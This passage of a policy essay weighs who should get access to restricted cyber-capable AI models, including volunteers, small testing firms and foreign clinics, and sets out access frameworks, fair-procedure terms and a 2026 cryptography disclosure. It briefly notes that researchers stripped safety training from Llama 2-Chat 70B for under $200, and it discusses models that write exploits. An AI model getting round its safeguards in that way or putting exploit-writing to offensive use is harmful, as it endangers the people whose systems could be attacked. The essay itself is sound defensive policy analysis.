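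In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice and produces a podcast, Buterin takes seriously both the danger that AI escapes human control and the danger of a totalitarian world government. He fears that putting all the power into one organization to prevent an AI disaster would create a Big Brother that nobody could escape. A temporary lead could also become permanent, because if progress keeps accelerating, whoever is slightly ahead can pull further away from everyone else.

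d/acc doesn't imply that everyone should have an exploit writer. Buterin wants to favor defense over attack, so the idea supports free scanners, patches and detection rules much more clearly than it supports exploit chains. The hard cases are tools that spread power but also help attackers, such as strong open-weight models. A criminal who shuts down a town's water supply threatens its residents' freedom too.

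How much restrictions should worry people depends on how few companies control the technology. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) borrows George Orwell's idea that complex, expensive weapons such as tanks favor despots, while muskets and rifles favor democracy. In 2022, language models looked like tanks to Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union. By 2025, Stanley found the situation much less clear and saw reasons to hope that the models would end up more like muskets, because more companies could build them and open models might come to compete with the best. Stanley warns that a few companies could exclude people from models that everyone relies on, much as credit card companies block payments to some businesses and journalists.

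The restrictions of 2026 made this worry more immediate. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limiting access to Mythos concentrates control over AI, whether Anthropic or the government imposes the limits. The think tank CEPA says that AI companies may not have wanted this authority but are writing the rules because regulators have been slow.

For now, competition limits any one company's power to deny people access. Someone whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI or use an open-weight model that is some months behind. The liberty argument is therefore a good reason to keep those alternatives legal and to prevent companies from agreeing on a shared blacklist, but it doesn't show that any one company must serve everyone. The argument would be much stronger if the alternatives disappeared, for instance because a government banned open-weight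 models.

Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that people should have a legal right against private companies because large platforms have power similar to a government's. The right would let people use AI agents of their choice to reach their own data and the systems they depend on. Boulos works for a company that builds tools for such agents and would benefit from the change. The right might help if a supplier prevented the clinic's security agent from reading the clinic's own records, but it wouldn't give the clinic access to a restricted model.

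### What the law requires

One of the most relevant court decisions comes from Germany, where the state of Baden-Württemberg let its police secretly install software on people's devices to read their messages. Four individuals and three organizations complained that the police would have a reason to keep quiet about flaws they could use to get into devices. Criminals might then find the same flaws and use them against anyone.

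The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021) that fundamental rights oblige the state to help protect computer systems from attacks by others. This general duty becomes specific when an authority knows of a flaw that the software's developer doesn't. The court gave three reasons: such flaws can cause great damage, users can't effectively protect themselves, and the authority could do something about the flaw.

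The law must therefore make the authority weigh, for each flaw it wants to keep secret, how likely others are to learn of it against how much the police would gain from using it. The authority must tell the developer about the flaw unless the interest in secrecy outweighs the risk.

But the judges did not let people demand that the police stop using unknown flaws altogether or report every flaw immediately. Legislators also have wide freedom to decide how to protect people. The court will step in only if they do nothing, choose plainly unsuitable measures, or fall far short of that goal.

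The judges dismissed the complaint as inadmissible because the complainants had not shown why existing data protection and cybersecurity laws were inadequate, and had not gone to the administrative courts first. The GFF, the German civil rights group behind the case, still considers the ruling a win because of its reasoning, but says Germany has not yet put the required safeguards in place.

The reasoning is useful for small defenders because it is based partly on the fact that people can't handle unknown flaws alone. It also covers organizations, though their protection may be narrower than an individual's. But it offers them protection by the state, and a German clinic couldn't use it to demand a model from the government, let alone from OpenAI.

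Much of the reasoning would also apply to an AI company that has found thousands of unrepaired flaws. The flaws could do great damage, users can't protect themselves, and the company knows about them. Anthropic already has a policy of reporting such flaws to the people who can fix them, and doing so seems to be a moral duty rather than just a courtesy. The legal duty in the German case, however, binds the state, not companies, although German courts do let fundamental rights influence how they interpret private law.

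Some legal scholars have proposed a human right to cybersecurity, which could extend the German idea to other countries. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, so such a right would probably do more to get governments to pay for a water utility's repairs than to get a company to open its access program. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to respect human rights and help remedy harms they cause, but the principles aren't legally binding. A new right would also need more detail to be useful. The German judges left so much to legislators because they considered the state's duties of protection "essentially unspecified".

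A private company may therefore have to take reasonable care not to endanger people, though courts have barely begun to decide what that means for AI. None of these rules requires the company to supply a model to a particular defender.

### Which claim each argument supports

A claim here can mean non-interference, provision or a fair decision. The table gives the reading that each argument supports best.

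| Argument | What people can claim | From whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | Non-interference with tools they already have or can get elsewhere | Mainly governments | Serious danger to third parties, if others provide good protection instead |
| Creating a risk | Provision of protection, such as repairs or compensation | Developers, according to how much danger they create | Restricting the model may already be reasonable care |
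| Fairness | A fair decision, and some provision for people whom selective access leaves worse off | Whoever chooses who gets access | Early access for some may protect everyone |
| Liberty | Non-interference with alternatives, and a fair decision from any supplier that people can't easily replace | Governments and dominant companies | Spreading attack tools also threatens liberty |
| The state's duty of protection | Provision of protection, and a fair weighing before the state keeps a flaw secret | Governments | Legislators choose the means |

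None of these arguments shows that everyone has a right to the strongest model. The volunteer's best claims are to use other tools without interference and to get a fair decision about access from a company that restricts its tools. These claims are unusually strong because the volunteer can protect many other people and can show a specific need.

A claim to provision would help the water utility more, since nobody there could do much with a model. The utility can make that claim first against its government, which is responsible for public safety, and then against the developers whose models have made attacks easier. A firewall and someone to install it would largely satisfy both claims.

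## Which access rules would serve small defenders at acceptable risk?

No single access rule would serve all small defenders well, so a workable system probably needs several, each for a different kind of help. A volunteer with a disputed bug report could use a strong model directly, while a clinic without technical staff would gain more from having someone else make the repairs.

Three applicants show how the main proposals differ. The volunteer maintains the free unpacking program alone. A five-person firm tests small businesses' systems with their permission. The clinic depends on foreign suppliers because nobody in its country builds frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

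### Choosing recipients by risk and reach

*Asymmetry by Design*, published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has the most detailed framework for deciding who gets a capability. It describes three approaches. Developers "promote access" to lower-risk capabilities by offering them openly and encouraging defenders to adopt them. They "manage access" to medium-risk capabilities by choosing recipients and controlling use. For the most dangerous capabilities, they "deny by default" and give access to only a few defenders.

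To choose between these, a developer first tests the model in each area of security work and rates it from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score, so a model that scores 2 at spotting intrusions and 5 at writing exploits is rated 5. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source programs, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It rates them on maturity (how safely and effectively they could use the model) and criticality (how much depends on them). Finally, it picks an approach and designs the controls.

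Makers of operating systems come first because they score high on both measures. Utilities and similar organizations also come first, since they are critical but need help. Next come security researchers and others with the skill to protect many people. The testing firm might belong in this group, and so might the volunteer, whose code is in thousands of programs. A small clinic scores low on both measures, and in IAPS's example of a high-risk model, small businesses get no special access.

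If only the highest score counts, the volunteer could have to wait for harmless patches because the same model also writes dangerous exploits. But IAPS lets developers mix the approaches, so a company could promote access to patching while denying access to exploit writing.

OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration". According to Ee and Kraprayoon, the company distributes its models broadly, adjusts safeguards to how much it trusts each user, and plans to extend the program to allied democracies over time. The volunteer and the firm would get access sooner under this approach than under one that starts with a few dozen large organizations. The clinic's access would depend on whether its country counts as an ally. Ee and Kraprayoon objected in June that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection where it was most needed, though OpenAI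 has since added subsidies and some hands-on help.

### Graduated access for every AI system

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes access tiers for all AI systems, including those with no special security skills. Systems for learning would be open to anyone. Systems for research and development would require registration and, as they grow more capable, proof of identity. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organizations for approved purposes, with every use logged and no downloadable copies.

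Four measures decide a system's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and its declared use. The highest result wins:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequence, use)

A coding assistant that is tier 2 on capability but tier 3 on autonomy therefore goes in tier 3. Because the volunteer isn't an organization, they could lose access under this rule, even for writing patches, to frontier models that anyone can buy today. That would be a large loss, because their work protects many other people.

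The proposal is more attractive on who decides. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to publish the criteria and certify each system's tier, so that companies no longer decide alone which defenders matter. A shared decision would also save the testing firm from applying to each company separately. But if the body wrongly rejected the firm, it might be shut out everywhere, whereas today it can try another company.

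Toh and Jain also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, for less than $200. This is a good reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Withholding them doesn't help with copies that people have already downloaded, or with a developer in a country that ignores the rules.

### Market release and its limits

R Street would let the market decide who gets the strongest models. It argues that tiered access encourages companies to spend money on lawyers, compliance and public relations instead of research, and that large firms can afford this more easily than startups. It adds that defenders can permanently remove flaws that attackers can only exploit.

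All three applicants could subscribe on the day of release. The volunteer could test the stranger's report, and the firm could offer better tests at once. The clinic would have the same model as its attackers but nobody to act on the model's advice. R Street's point about permanent repair holds only for defenders who can make the repair or quickly install one that someone else has made.

The Stimson Center shares the worry about concentrated power but concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. It mainly objects that restricting access absorbs money and attention that should go to patching and stronger infrastructure. It notes that, in the same period, the US administration proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million. On this view, a restriction is defensible if it ends and if governments use the time to make those improvements.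 The improvements would do more for the clinic than open release, provided the clinic's own government paid for them.

### Guarantees for countries without frontier labs

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access. The US published no criteria for its June order, and customers abroad usually had no remedy under their contracts. A useful guarantee might require several weeks' notice before a government cuts off a model, and exempt hospitals and utilities from the cutoff unless they have misused the model.

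Such a promise can still fail in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Guarantees can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

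They therefore also recommend that governments run open-weight or licensed models on computers they control, as a fallback. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. Governments should also keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, in case a later rule blocks the download. The clinic might eventually use such a service through its health ministry, but negotiating and building it would probably take years.

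### Help without handing over the model

A security firm can use a restricted model for its clients and give them only the findings and repairs, so a thief who steals a client's password can't use the model to write exploits. Ee and Kraprayoon favor companies that already protect many customers, because improving their tools helps all of those customers at once. If the five-person firm tests one client a week, approving five people helps about 50 organizations a year.

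IAPS describes a stricter version for the most dangerous models, in which a government or other owner keeps the model to itself and attacks other organizations' systems at their request. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt suggest that the US government first try automated penetration tests on its own networks. If these worked, CISA could offer more tests to local governments and infrastructure operators.

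The people who need these services might not be able to afford them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A firm could limit this cost by using a cheaper model for routine checks and Mythos only for findings that remain unclear. The firm would also hold reports on every client's weaknesses, making it a much more attractive target for thieves than any one clinic.

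Public bodies could also scan shared software and pay for the repairs. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose this for software the US government developed itself, since nobody else is responsible for patching it. The same method could cover widely used open-source programs. Ee and Kraprayoon point to UPGRADE, a US health research program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools.

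Under a public program, the volunteer could get a tested patch without showing a passport, and the clinic would get it in the next update. Nationality wouldn't matter much, because an order like June's restricts a model, not the programs repaired with it. As with Glasswing's repairs, the clinic would still have to install the updates and fix its own booking page. Intelligence agencies would also want the program's list of unrepaired flaws, so the law should require the program to report every flaw to the people who can fix it.

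### The three applicants under each design

The waiting times in the table are rough judgments, except where a company has published a target.

| Design | Volunteer | Five-person testing firm | Clinic abroad | Remaining misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS framework | Help with patches at once; riskier tools after vetting | Riskier tools after vetting, probably in weeks | No special access; repairs made by others | Stolen accounts and dishonest applicants |
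| Controlled acceleration | Looser safeguards within days, if the identity check works | A more permissive model within weeks | Nothing until its country joins | The same, with many more accounts |
| Graduated access for all AI | Weaker models at once; probably no frontier models | Frontier models after independent vetting, perhaps in months | Frontier models only if it passes vetting | Low for hosted models; open-weight models from elsewhere remain |
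| Market release | Everything on release day | Everything on release day | Everything on release day, but nobody to use it | Highest, since attackers start on the same day |
| Temporary restriction with public investment | Help with repairs first, the model later | The model later | Depends on its own government | Rises when the restriction ends |
| Negotiated guarantees | No change | No change | Access through its government, probably after years | Misuse or theft in more countries |
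| Security firms working for clients | Help only if somebody pays | Becomes a supplier once approved | A test and a repair plan within weeks, if a firm may work there | One break-in can expose many clients |
| Public scanning and repair | A tested patch, after a wait | Safer software but no tool | Repairs through ordinary updates | Theft or secret use of unrepaired flaws |

Public repair should probably come first because it offers the volunteer and the clinic the most protection for the least added danger. But it will have a queue, and the volunteer may need an answer this week. Individual access is therefore worth keeping, with more weight given to evidence that the applicant maintains the code. The testing firm needs managed access because it can't do its job with patches alone, and the clinic needs such firms to be allowed to work across borders.

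Market release is the only design that would immediately let everyone use these models to write exploits. The benefit doesn't seem worth the risk while open-weight models are still clearly worse at this, since only the firm regularly needs full exploits, and it could get access through vetting within weeks. The case for releasing code review and patching to everyone is much stronger.

### What a fair procedure would cost

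An applicant can be treated unfairly under any design that involves selection. Six terms would reduce this, and each has a price.

| Term | What the company would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | List the evidence that qualifies someone for each task, and the countries it serves | Dishonest applicants learn what to forge |
| Deadlines | Decide within, say, two days for individuals and two weeks for firms | Hurried reviewers make more mistakes |
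| Reasons | Name the problem, such as an unreadable document or weak evidence of need | Repeated attempts may reveal how it detects fraud |
| Human appeal | Let a person reconsider the decision and overturn it | Staff time |
| Privacy limits | Delete identity documents soon after the check and keep only the result | Banned users can return more easily, and misuse is harder to trace |
| Expiry | Lift a restriction once a public model does the task equally well | Regular independent tests, and a more convenient service for attackers |

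Reviewing appeals would probably cost a company little. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month and refuses 10% of them, and half of the refused applicants appeal. At half an hour per appeal, the reviews would take 250 hours a month, which is less than the work of two full-time reviewers. Difficult cases would take longer, but even five times as much work would be a small expense for a company of this size.

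A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the company misses it. The company could pass the case to a senior reviewer and meanwhile offer the safest useful help, such as running the volunteer's test itself and reporting the result. Automatic approval would reward attackers who flood the system with applications, and automatic refusal would make the deadline worthless.

A company can give a specific reason for refusing an applicant without revealing much. Telling the applicants in Saudi Arabia and South Korea "We don't serve your country" would have saved them a lot of effort, if that was the problem. But a company could fairly keep signals of fraud from the applicant, as long as the person hearing the appeal can see them.

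Limits on identity data matter most to people with reason to fear their own government or a foreign one. But deleting documents still leaves the firm's requests to the model, which describe holes in its clients' networks. A company that stores these requests to look for misuse has to protect them just as carefully. IAPS accepts that monitoring may deter honest defenders and suggests technical methods that reveal patterns of use without exposing the underlying data.

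Restrictions should expire task by task, because open-weight models catch up on some tasks sooner than others. If independent tests confirmed that GLM‑5.3 had matched Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them, the restriction on finding them would lapse and the one on exploiting them would stay. Dropping the identity check for the first task would remove little protection, since anyone the company refused could already use GLM‑5.3, and the company could still monitor for misuse.

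### When users can't repair the flaw

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

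The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and urged everyone to switch to those standards faster. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine their assumptions. Without these details, people online spread rumors that banks were days or weeks from disaster.

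This is the hardest case for a claim to access, because users can't fix a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method. Someone has to replace the method, and both ends of a connection must support the new one. The clinic has to wait for the makers of its browser, records system and devices. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

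Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once they break the encryption, so switching to new encryption before then is not enough, as it would be with an ordinary flaw. Suppose the clinic needs three years to switch, attackers need ten years to break the old encryption, and patient records must stay private for 20. The clinic finishes seven years before the attackers, but anyone who recorded the files it sends this year can read them for the last ten of those 20 years.

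Market release works badly here because a public model that could find these weaknesses would help attackers immediately, and none of the three applicants could use it to make a repair. IAPS's "deny by default" fits much better, because a few recipients, namely standards bodies and the developers of browsers and encryption libraries, could act for everyone. Public money could then help smaller projects adopt the new methods. The testing firm could list which of its clients' systems still use the old methods, and it wouldn't need a restricted model to do so.

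Programs should also make it easier to replace encryption methods the next time. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change methods as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single one. Separate research published by Anthropic shows why, because it found theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods. CyberScoop reports that the weaknesses are not serious enough to stop using either method.

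The clinic abroad is also at a disadvantage because the companies reported to the US government first. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that British and Australian agencies joined the call to switch. Other governments may know only what is public. A negotiated guarantee should therefore cover early warnings as well as access to models, even though each additional government informed makes a leak more likely.

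Some people responded by arguing that American AI companies should stop this kind of research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, disagrees (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems, but she argues that slowing discovery itself would be a mistake. She reasons that people can trust a method only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

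OpenAI and Anthropic cite Goldwasser in their statement. Her argument supports continuing their research but is harder to reconcile with their new safeguards. Goldwasser credits open inquiry and independent review for much of cryptography's strength, and a filter that blocks new attacks may also block the university researchers who do this work. The companies could give such researchers managed access and let some of them check the secret findings, though more people might then leak them.

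Ordinary users have a stronger claim to information than to the model. If the companies named the affected standards, the clinic would know what to replace first, but attackers would also know where to look. The companies could commit to naming the standards once most major software supports a replacement, or sooner if someone else finds the weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Before a clinic buys equipment that it will use for ten years, it needs to know whether that equipment can also switch to the new standards.
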